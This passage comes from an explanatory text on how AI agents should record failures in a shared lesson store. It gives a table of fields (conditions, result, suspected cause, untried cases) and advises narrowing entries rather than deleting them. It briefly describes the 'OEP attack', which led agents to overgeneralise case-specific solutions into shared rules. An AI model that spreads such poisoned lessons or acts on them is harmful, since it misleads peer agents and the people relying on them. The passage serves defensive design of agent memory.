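| What to record | Example | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt | Version 2.1, with the standard install command | Whether its own plan is really the same |
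| The conditions | The machine, operating system, language version and date | What its own situation shares with the attempt |
| The observed result | "Compiler not found", with a link to the full output | Which causes the evidence rules out |
| The suspected cause, marked as a guess | The machine has no compiler | Whether that cause applies to its own task |
| What nobody has tried | Other versions, and a machine with a compiler | Where the lesson has no evidence behind it |
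| The lessons that the agent had read | None | Whether the failure is independent of earlier entries |

A short note about the failure could read, "Version 2.1 did not install on the build machine on 3 December. The error was 'compiler not found'. I have not tried it with a compiler or tried another version." This is longer than "the library does not install", but it doesn't discourage a peer whose machine has a compiler from trying.

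A summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop its limits, so the untried cases are the easiest part to lose. The OEP attack exploited this tendency by leading agents to turn solutions that were right for particular cases into general rules. A designer can require separate fields for scope and evidence, as DeLM does, but an agent can still fill them in wrongly. Wang's failure records all had a scope label, but they still misled an agent on one task with new equations.

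Agents should use later results to narrow an entry instead of replacing it. If a peer installs version 2.1 on a machine with a compiler, it should add that success to the original entry rather than delete the entry, because the warning still holds for machines without a compiler.
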